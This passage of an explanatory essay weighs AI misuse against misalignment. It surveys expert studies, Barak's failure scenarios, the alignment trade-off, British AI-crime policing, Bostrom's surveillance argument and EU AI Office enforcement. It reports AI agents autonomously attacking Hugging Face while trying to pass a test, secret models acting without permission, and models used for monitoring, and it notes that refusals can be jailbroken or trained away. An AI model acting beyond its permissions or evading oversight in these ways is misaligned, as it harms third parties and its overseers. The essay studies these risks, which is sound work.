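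If misuse had a 1.4% chance each year instead of 1%, the two dangers would be almost equal over ten years. The author's most pessimistic route to 5% requires humanity to have only a one in three chance of reaching year six, which means misuse would need about a 20% chance of ending civilisation every year. The yearly risks are also unlikely to stay fixed. The risk of misuse may grow as more people become able to cause a catastrophe, and the risk of losing control may grow as AI systems become more capable.

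### What experts expect by 2030

In this example, switching from a five-year to a twenty-year horizon changes the answer completely, so a survey's choice of horizon matters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used five years in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks by how much harm each might do by late 2030. MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced the results that June in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* and reported participants from 37 countries.

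The experts answered anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds they saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their answers. For each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that they take practical, affordable precautions.

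| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to catastrophic misuse, is about four percentage points above misalignment. This lead is weak because the uncertainty range around the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The two figures also come from different groups of experts, since each expert rated only the risks they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment.

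The highest figure, 21.5%, is for "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes through a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon could plausibly go under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". Nobody knows how much of the 21.5% the experts would have assigned to malicious people, so the survey can't settle whether misuse or misalignment is more likely.

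The percentages are even less informative about severity, because "catastrophic" would cover both human extinction and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. They therefore can't confirm or refute the view that loss of control is the main danger because it could be permanent.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own fields. The experts did not agree on a main danger. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was named by only 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

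The probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although their threshold for a catastrophe was far higher, at 800 million deaths. Inflating every figure equally would not change the ranking, but specialists in bioweapons and specialists in misalignment may exaggerate by different amounts.

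The experts estimated that precautions would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from both misuse and misalignment. These estimates don't establish that effort helps equally against both, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how difficult each risk would be to reduce or what the precautions would be. They also point out that a risk with a high rating can fall further.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the results alongside the break-in at Hugging Face, which had been in the news the week before, but the experts had finished answering eight months earlier. They might well rate misalignment higher now, though they have also had a year of AI-assisted hacking to consider.

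### Why informed people disagree

Individual estimates can vary widely around the 17% average for misalignment. According to one summary of the experts' comments, some thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with today's kinds of AI.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, last revised in September) examines how such disagreements arise, using long-form interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. The interviews run from the first episode, in April 2018, to episode 493, in March 2026, with two episodes missing.

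Language models analysed the arguments because so many hours of them would have been hard to compare by hand. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke it down into conclusions and supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked their work against the source and made the final decision. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that an argument needed but the guest had left unsaid.

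On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met, and looked for premises that could not both be true. They then picked out the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

About 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. So the guests mostly agreed about what AI could do at the time and that extinction would be bad, but disagreed about how AI would develop and what would follow.

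Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safeguards can keep up with AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for developers to add safeguards along the way, whereas Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, so that no safety guarantee stays valid. LeCun also thinks that good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy answers that neither point helps if humanity can't recover from the first failure.

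#### Eight speakers and twelve

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the mechanism they describe. Eight speakers said AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger comes from human misuse. Twelve said a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would push humanity aside or destroy it.

Someone who thinks people are the problem could be an optimist or a pessimist about extinction, so these figures are not a vote of twelve to eight. The study classes the eight as optimists because they cited human misuse as a reason to doubt that AI itself would destroy humanity. It classes three other arguments, each from a different speaker, as pessimistic because they describe malevolent people using AI to cause a catastrophe. Seven speakers feared that a few organisations or states would use powerful AI to control everyone else. Koçak and colleagues say the real dispute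 is whether human misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it.

The counts also depend heavily on one podcast. Fridman chooses the guests and asks most of the questions, so the counts leave out biologists he never invited and guests he never asked about bioweapons. Guests in 2018 were discussing much weaker systems than guests in 2026, and the last interview took place four months before the attack on Hugging Face. Counting speakers also gives a passing remark the same weight as an argument someone has spent ten years developing.

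There is less reason to worry that the models invented arguments. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning, found no fabrications, and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the later grouping that produced the eight and the twelve.

The finding about values needs some caution too, because people often leave their values unstated and the models had to infer more than 40% of the value judgements. But it agrees with a separate project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk argued with each other for months, and most of their disagreement was also about causes and forecasts.

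If so, new evidence should be able to change some minds. The eight speakers claim that AI systems only do what people direct them to do, but agents that choose their own victims are evidence against this. The forecasts will be harder to test because the systems they describe do not exist yet.

### Catastrophes with no main cause

In the July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, imagines that the arrival of advanced AI has gone very badly and lists five ways this could have happened. The first two are catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment. In the third, a few people take power within a democracy, either by using AI to dismantle its institutions or by becoming so rich that nobody else has any influence. In the fourth, AI lets authoritarian countries dominate democratic ones. He calls the fifth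 a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine and no single one is to blame.

Barak is fairly calm about the first two. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though he is less sure about bioweapons. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misread a task or pursue it in unacceptable ways but do not secretly work towards an unrelated aim. He therefore thinks one model can monitor another with little risk that the two will conspire.

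The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the first part of this description, since everything they did was connected with passing a test. They fit the second part less well, since hundreds of them worked together. But they all had the same kind of task and none was assigned to monitor the others, so the episode does not show that a monitor would have joined in.

If things do go badly, Barak guesses it will be through the hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people lose their jobs and blame AI, and then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and stops the release of new models, so only AI companies and national security agencies have the best ones. News gets out that some of these secret models have acted in the outside world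 without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

That story includes misuse and misalignment, but neither would be a catastrophe by itself. Historians would have trouble saying which was the main danger, just as they still argue about what caused the First World War. The story is only a guess, and with so many steps it is unlikely to happen exactly that way. But it shows a weakness in the example with invented numbers, which treats the two dangers as separate events that either end civilisation or do nothing. A survivable act of misuse could also make a later loss of control more likely, for instance by pushing developers to work on AI in secret.

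Barak also warns that a remedy for one of his five scenarios may worsen another. To prevent misuse, a government might restrict the best models to a few trusted organisations. That would give those organisations a great deal of power, which is the third scenario. Wide access would spread power more evenly but also let more criminals use the models. He favours narrow restrictions aimed at dangers that have been measured.

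### When safer AI is easier to misuse

A similar conflict arises within AI systems, because obedience makes a system safer but also easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the alignment trade-off.

The trade-off depends on whose wishes the AI system follows. Alignment does not by definition increase the danger of misuse, because a system that served everybody's interests would have nobody left to harm. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that in practice, whoever controls a system can use the same alignment techniques to realign it with a smaller group, such as one government or one company's directors.

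The danger also depends on whether the system updates its goals when its owner's wishes change. A system that did so would be far more useful to a would-be dictator, whose plans would change from week to week, than one with fixed goals. But the system with fixed goals is riskier in another way, since it might keep pursuing an aim after its owners had realised it was a mistake.

Three approaches to alignment illustrate the problem:

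- **Learning from feedback.** People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In one version another AI system does the comparing. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which suits a criminal as well as anyone else. Developers also use feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often jailbreak the model or train the refusals away.
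- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them directly. The same method could make a model more deceptive. It requires access to the model's inner workings, so the people best placed to abuse it are the developers, anyone who steals the weights, and anyone at all if the weights are public.
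- **Corrigibility.** A corrigible system lets people correct it and change its goals. This is valuable if the original goals were wrong, but it also means that a thief or a new ruler could give the system goals of their own.

In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Claude hindered the hackers by giving them made-up logins, so a more honest model would have been more useful to them. But it might also have been better at recognising the job as espionage and refusing it, so the overall effect would depend on which part of the training had improved.

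Making AI systems less autonomous doesn't avoid the conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a system with few goals of its own is less likely to try to take over, but it also cannot decide to resist a user who wants to do harm. A highly capable agent with the goal of preventing its own misuse might succeed, but people would then have to trust its judgement about what counts as misuse, and might be unable to overrule it.

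Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their argument is speculative. It concerns systems far more capable than people and covers only a few alignment techniques. They do not recommend giving up on alignment, since a technique that greatly reduced the chance of a takeover could be worth a small increase in misuse. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is not yet possible to say which techniques would be worth that increase.

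#### Measures that reduce both dangers

Some technical work seems to avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual inputs, including attempts to trick it. A robust model would be harder for a criminal to manipulate and less likely to go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. However, if its goals were already bad, it might also be harder to correct. Developers could also extend the limits and monitoring they use against misaligned systems to cover misuse, by tracking who uses a system and how.

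Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about rules and institutions. If companies and countries were not racing each other, they would have more time to deal with both dangers. Outside experts could assess a system's risks before its release, and clear liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm, whether a customer or the system itself caused it. Companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are, as banks do. People may disagree about how well these measures would work, but a measure that works against one danger has no obvious tendency to worsen the other.

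Barak's list of steps that would help in most of his scenarios only partly overlaps with this one. He wants stronger cybersecurity, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and laws against using AI for surveillance or to grab power. But he puts technical safety and alignment first, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would want to know which techniques he means. He argues that nobody could trust AI to help supervise a government, for example, unless it reliably followed its instructions. That is true, but a government trying to escape supervision would also want AI that reliably followed its instructions.

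Whether to release open-weight models is one of the few policy questions on which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a likely trade-off. Publishing a model's weights gives more people the chance to misuse it and makes it harder to ensure that every copy stays aligned. It also lets independent researchers study the model's safety and prevents a few companies or governments from keeping the most powerful systems to themselves. Whether the harms outweigh the benefits probably depends on how capable the model is and how concentrated power already is, so the right answer may change from one generation of models to the next.

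## Police units for crimes committed with AI

Most crimes people commit with AI today are old ones, such as fraud, password theft and making images of child abuse. They are far from catastrophic, but they happen every day, and governments have to decide whether existing police squads can handle them or AI crime needs its own unit.

*AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton 2025), published in March 2025 by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency (NCA). The NCA leads British work against serious and organised crime. Joe Burton, a professor of international security at Lancaster University, and his co-authors had spent four months consulting officials, companies and police in Britain and Europe.

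### The evidence for a taskforce

Burton found that criminals were still at an early stage with AI but were using it much more, especially for financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually by email) and romance scams. In one of the report's examples, criminals stole $25 million using a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) of a company's chief financial officer. Jones, who covered the report for The Register, explained that AI also lets criminals who write poor English send emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes a workshop that the institute helped to run that month, where participants discussed multilingual chatbots that keep several romance scams going at once.

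The evidence on child abuse material has since strengthened. According to the National Crime Agency's *Online Harms* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, discovered 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. It placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe class. The charity confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports that year, 7% more than in 2024, and realistic AI images contributed to the rise.

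AI's effect on fraud is much harder to measure. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) estimates that people in England and Wales suffered over four million frauds in the year to September 2025, or 45% of all crime in the national survey. Nobody knows how many involved AI. The NCA has seen criminals use AI to forge identity documents, translate scripts and write fraudulent emails in bulk, but found no evidence that the overall fraud threat changed substantially during 2025. AI may have changed how people commit fraud more than how often they do it. It may also have increased some kinds of fraud. Bank and credit account fraud rose by 19% in the year to September 2025, but the Home Office says it does not yet understand what drives this kind of fraud.

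The case for a taskforce was strong for abuse images but rather weak for fraud, where it relied heavily on interviews and striking examples. The lack of data is partly a reason to create the taskforce, because one of its main jobs would be to collect the missing figures.

### What the taskforce would do

The taskforce would sit in the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit, with funding from the Home Office, and act as a single point of contact on AI crime. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025) lists its tasks. The taskforce would gather data from police forces on which AI tools criminals use, and how and where they use them, and keep a central database of the tools. It would also look for the points at which criminals struggle to adopt AI, and work with companies and the security services to make those points harder to get past. For example, if most gangs depended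 on a few sellers of jailbroken models, arresting the sellers might do more good than pursuing the gangs one at a time.

Burton also wanted police to adopt AI much faster. The NCA would publish regular assessments of how criminals were misusing AI, so that the people who test models would know what to test for. The AI Security Institute would make fraud an immediate priority in its tests for misuse.

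An NCA spokesperson told The Register that the agency welcomed the attention to the issue and that the recommendations "will be closely examined", but did not commit to adopting them. The agency also pointed out that one of its directors, Alex Murray, was already leading national police work on AI.

### What Britain set up

By December 2026 the government had divided much of this work between two new bodies, neither quite the taskforce Burton proposed.

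The first is PoliceAI, a national centre that opened on 10 June 2026 with Murray as interim director. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) describes about 50 staff serving all 43 police forces in England and Wales, with £75 million from the Home Office over three years. In January the government had put the figure at £115 million, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). The centre's early projects are tools for preparing case files, sorting images of child abuse and searching CCTV.

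PoliceAI also houses a Threat Hub, which coordinates the police response to criminal misuse of AI. The hub is the closest equivalent to Burton's taskforce. It gives forces training and tools for detecting deepfakes, starting with deepfake image abuse. But PoliceAI's main job is to save police time, and the College of Policing, which hosts it, sets professional standards and does not investigate crime.

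The Home Office and the NCA lead the second body, the Online Crime Centre, which was due to start work in April 2026 with £31 million. It covers online fraud and common kinds of cybercrime, whether or not the criminals used AI. *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad* (Markson, 2026) describes a partnership in which police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone networks and technology companies will pool their data and shut down the accounts, websites and phone numbers that gangs rely on.

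This division makes some sense, because a victim of fraud loses the same money whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email, and a squad that took only AI cases would first have to work out which cases involved AI. The disadvantage is that the people who study criminal AI work in a different organisation from the people who disrupt fraud. The government plans to merge the NCA, the College of Policing and several other bodies into a National Police Service, which might bring the two groups together.

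### Europol, Interpol and the FBI

Europol, the European Union's police agency, supports national forces, as its *Organised crime online* explains. It passes on intelligence and helps coordinate operations, while national police make the arrests. Europol's yearly cybercrime assessment, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), warns of a widening "velocity gap" between criminals and the police. Burton had recommended a working group on AI crime within Europol's cybercrime taskforce, with British participation, so that countries would at least compare what they were seeing.

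Interpol, which links police forces worldwide, plans a Global Fraud Taskforce by 2029, with British support. The taskforce would coordinate arrests and seizures, disrupt scam centres through sanctions and travel restrictions, and work with the industries that criminals exploit. It would cover fraud in general, but it would reach places that Europol does not. Interpol has already coordinated Operation Serengeti 2.0, in which investigators from Britain and 18 African countries arrested over 1,200 people and recovered $97.4 million.

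The FBI, unlike Europol, can make its own arrests. It has warned organisations about AI hacking tools such as ARTEX, and it often works with foreign police. In October 2026 its officers joined an operation in London with 14 other agencies and 15 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. The National Crime Agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud* reports almost 30 arrests, mostly in Ghana and Nigeria, and the removal of 3.7 million online accounts and profiles.

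That is more than 120,000 accounts for each arrest. Companies can stop fraud from many accounts at once by deleting them, but criminals can open new ones, and AI makes it easier to fill these with convincing photographs and messages. Arrests have a longer-lasting effect but take far more work.

### One fraud from complaint to charge

A police unit for AI crime needs technical staff, its own AI tools, legal access to AI companies' records, international cooperation, and a way to record when criminals have used AI. British police have some of each, but a hypothetical case shows where they would need more.

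A bookkeeper at a roofing firm in Leeds gets a video call from someone who appears to be her boss. The caller says a supplier has changed banks and asks her to pay £40,000 into the new account. The next day she finds out that the call was a deepfake.

She complains to Report Fraud, the national service that replaced Action Fraud in 2026. It sorts each report by type of crime and sends it to the police. The Home Office plans to review the categories for recording fraud in 2027, and unless they cover the use of AI, her case may be recorded like any other payment to a false supplier. Even a box marked "AI" would only partly solve the problem, because many victims never find out that a voice or face was artificial. Investigators would need to add that information when they discovered it, and Burton's central database would be incomplete if they forgot.

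Police then have to examine the call, if anyone recorded it. This requires a good detection tool and someone who knows how far to trust it. One academic told Burton's team that there was an "enormous gap" between the technical ability of British police and the problem. The Threat Hub is supposed to supply tools and training, but PoliceAI has 50 staff, little more than one for each force, and most of its announced projects are unrelated to deepfakes. The Home Office does not expect to finish its plan for police skills until 2028, or to have a proper career path for specialists in economic crime until 2029.

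If the criminal made the deepfake with a commercial service, the company may have the customer's name, payment card details and a log of their requests. Detectives would first have to identify the company and then get its records, quite possibly from another country. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes preventing crime a lawful reason to share data, but a company can still refuse. The Home Office admits that legal uncertainties remain, especially across borders, and has asked for evidence on how to resolve them.

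None of this helps if the criminal ran an open-weight model on a computer at home. No company would have a customer account or log for the police to request, and no change in the law could create one. The detectives would have to trace the parts of the crime that used other people's systems, such as the bank account that received the £40,000, the account that placed the video call and the internet connection behind it. If those led to a suspect, officers could seize the computer and might find the model and the fake video on it, but this proof that AI was involved would come too late to help find the suspect.

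The trail would probably lead abroad, as over two-thirds of British fraud cases have an international element. What the police can do then depends on the country. In January 2026, intelligence from Meta led to an address in Nigeria, and within days the Nigerian police, with the NCA's support, raided a scam centre there and made several arrests. Britain signed an agreement on fraud with Nigeria in 2025 and another with Vietnam. Arrests are much less likely if a gang is in a country with no such agreement, or in one whose officials take a share of the profits.

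In Britain, fraud cases take over 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 days for the average case, partly because of the volume of digital evidence. Prosecutors would not need to prove that a suspect used AI, since English law punishes a dishonest false representation however the person made it. Poor records of AI use would therefore make the statistics unreliable more often than they would weaken a prosecution. The greater risk to a case is that nobody identifies a suspect.

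Courts in England and Wales sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025, or about one for every 1,100 estimated offences. That ratio doesn't measure a fraudster's chance of being caught, since one person may commit hundreds of frauds and the courts are dealing with crimes from earlier years. But the gap is far too wide for a small specialist unit to close through prosecutions. A taskforce would be more useful if it told banks, phone networks and model developers what to block, which is roughly the Online Crime Centre's approach.

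### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The police can tolerate not seeing what happens on a private computer if the worst result is a theft of £40,000. If one could help somebody kill millions of people, catching the culprit afterwards would be too late. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the theory of instrumental convergence, has worked out what this reasoning implies.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for ever or confiscated all the glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.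 In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom argues that this was luck, because nobody knew in advance that a bomb would require materials so hard to make.

His hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

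1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of coordination between states.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines "devastation" as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

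#### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom argues for preventive policing largely by ruling out the alternatives. If a very easy method of mass killing became known, censorship might delay its spread, but somebody else could rediscover it. Restricting the materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. The threat of prison deters most people, but not those who are willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred this way, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The remaining option is to stop each of them before they act, which would require a state to know what everybody is doing.

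He illustrates this with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the images and sound in real time. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews it and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. The tag's cameras would capture the deepfake on the home computer's screen.

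Bostrom calculates that the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person each year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is a price he supposes might be reached, not an estimate of the current cost. He thinks the system might even pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone exposed, so Bostrom's argument also requires some authority that could make every state comply.

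A forum post, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development is not inevitable. The first point has some support, as Bleek counted only two known attempts to use biological weapons by anyone outside a government. But those attempts were difficult, so their rarity reveals little about how many people would try an attack that took only an afternoon. The second point seems stronger, because slowing or redirecting one dangerous line of research, if governments can do it, is much less intrusive than watching eight billion people. Bostrom favours this approach where it works, but doubts that it could deal with every black ball.

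#### Error and tyranny

A system that watches everyone will make mistakes, and when real plotters are very rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. Suppose also, generously, that the system flags 99% of the plotters and only one in a thousand innocent people each year. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

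Many of the false alarms might end with an officer asking a question and apologising. But Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, though he does not recommend this. With 8,000 plotters, that policy would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

The other danger is that the system works as intended but the wrong people control it. Bostrom accepts that it could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down people who live differently. He also accepts that people who felt constantly watched might become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government powerful enough to impose the system everywhere, there might be no other country left to show that life could be better.

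He offers three replies. First, a state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, since a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Second, the system could use "structured transparency", which requires several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it and shows officials only the information they need. Third, a careful project in calm times could prevent a more brutal one in a crisis. Even if the risk of tyranny rose somewhat, he thinks that might be worth accepting for the sake of survival.

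Structured transparency is the most useful of these, because it would stop a single corrupt officer or agency. It would help less against a government that has taken over the courts and regulators whose permission it is supposed to need. Bostrom himself says that nobody could make a standby system reliable overnight. The system would need a great deal of practice on real people to learn what suspicious behaviour looks like, so it would already be in use before the emergency it was meant for. The third reply depends on careful people keeping control of the project for decades.

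Bostrom does not claim to have settled whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as checking the staff of certain laboratories, tracking important materials and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order. These would cover the most worrying known case, biological weapons, with a tiny fraction of the expense and loss of freedom. They seem a much better choice unless somebody finds a black ball that they could not contain. The Panopticon would also have a gap as a defence against AI, because it tracks people through the tags they wear and would not track an AI system acting on its own.

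### Police use of AI and civil liberties

No British police force has proposed anything like a freedom tag, but much smaller systems can make the same kinds of mistake. The civil liberties group Liberty describes a database that Bristol City Council and the local police built to predict risk. It held information on over 90% of the city's population, including mental health records, and gave risk scores to adults and children. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* describes an American case in which a police programme used school records and other data to label a young man a potential threat, although he had committed no serious offence. Officers began turning up at his parents' home unannounced, sometimes several times a day, until the family moved away.

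Police officers can also misuse AI. Five days after PoliceAI opened, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reported that a Derbyshire officer accused of doing so was under investigation and off frontline duties. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) cites a BBC report that this is thought to be the first such case in Britain. The allegation is unproven, but a unit for AI crime would ask courts to trust its own AI-assisted evidence, and one proven fabrication could give every defendant a reason to challenge that evidence.

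Bad data could cause harm even if no one is dishonest. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that AI tools will learn the wrong patterns from incomplete or selective crime records. The government wants officers to do less paperwork, but if they record less, the tools meant to replace the paperwork may get worse.

Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for binding limits on the data police may feed into AI, independent tests before and during use, training for officers, and a named person responsible for each decision. It also calls for a traceable record of how each system reached its result, and a right for people to know when AI has affected a decision about them and to challenge it. An independent regulator would enforce these requirements.

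These safeguards address different failures. A traceable record would make it easier to show who had created false evidence and when. Limits on data would have kept mental health records out of a policing database, or at least forced somebody to justify putting them there. The right to challenge a decision matters for the Online Crime Centre too, because anyone who freezes very large numbers of accounts will freeze some belonging to innocent people. A shopkeeper who cannot pay her staff because her account is frozen needs a quick way to reach someone with the power to correct the mistake. Because customers' conversations in AI companies' records can be as private as a diary, a sensible further rule would require police to get a judge's approval before reading them, except in an emergency.

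PoliceAI has promised rigorous testing, human control over decisions and a public register of the AI that police forces use, with a first version due in autumn 2026. The register would improve on the situation in April 2025, when The Stack reported that the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, had found little public information about what these tools were or how forces used them.

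The main thing missing from PoliceAI's promises is an independent regulator. PoliceAI chooses the tools, tests them and distributes them to 43 forces, so it has an interest in finding that they work. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026) reports that Sir Mark Rowley, who runs London's Metropolitan Police, fears new legislation could hold back the force's plans for AI, drones and facial recognition. His concern is reasonable for simple tools, such as software that transcribes interviews, which don't need a lengthy inquiry. But a system that gives children risk scores or picks faces out of a crowd can do serious harm before anyone notices a fault, so an independent check is worth the delay.

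## Enforcement against companies that develop AI

In July 2016, OpenAI's leaders advertised for experts to "detect if someone is using a covert breakthrough AI system in the world" (Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, 2016, *Special projects*). They expected that as more organisations took up AI research, one might make a breakthrough in secret and use it maliciously. They suggested looking for signs of this in the news, financial markets and online games.

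Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a company's secret use of AI. A fund that beat the market every week might have a secret AI system or just inside information, and an observer could not tell which from share prices alone. Someone with the right to read the fund's computer records could find out much faster. The 2016 post also considered only malicious people. Ten years later, OpenAI most needed to detect covert AI activity on its own computers, where its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

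An authority that can make developers open their records has a better chance of catching both human misuse and dangerous autonomous AI. The few companies that can build the most capable models hold those models, the logs of what customers and agents do with them, and much of the computing power. The logs could reveal a customer or a group of agents planning a theft, and the developer could then close the account or retrain the model. Enforcement for open-weight models has to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

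### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that publishes a guide to the Act, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so this is ten million billion billion of them.)

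The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers of these models must address. The Commission's AI Office therefore deals with both misuse and autonomous AI.

The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The office can first demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or its panel of scientific advisers raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, who may ask for the source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A company can try to avoid such an order by offering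 commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower limit, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model. But the Future of Life Institute reads the Act as applying the 3% limit to these offences too, which matches the text of Article 101. With the lower limit, a company that expected to fail an inspection might have reduced its fine by refusing it.

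So far the office has used only the first of its powers. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesperson said in September it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations, and it later asked for more detail. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

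On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The office has very few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit in July, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported 38 in the new team. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030. METR's three investigators needed six days at OpenAI to examine part of one incident, so a team of this size could not investigate every serious incident at every developer in the same way.

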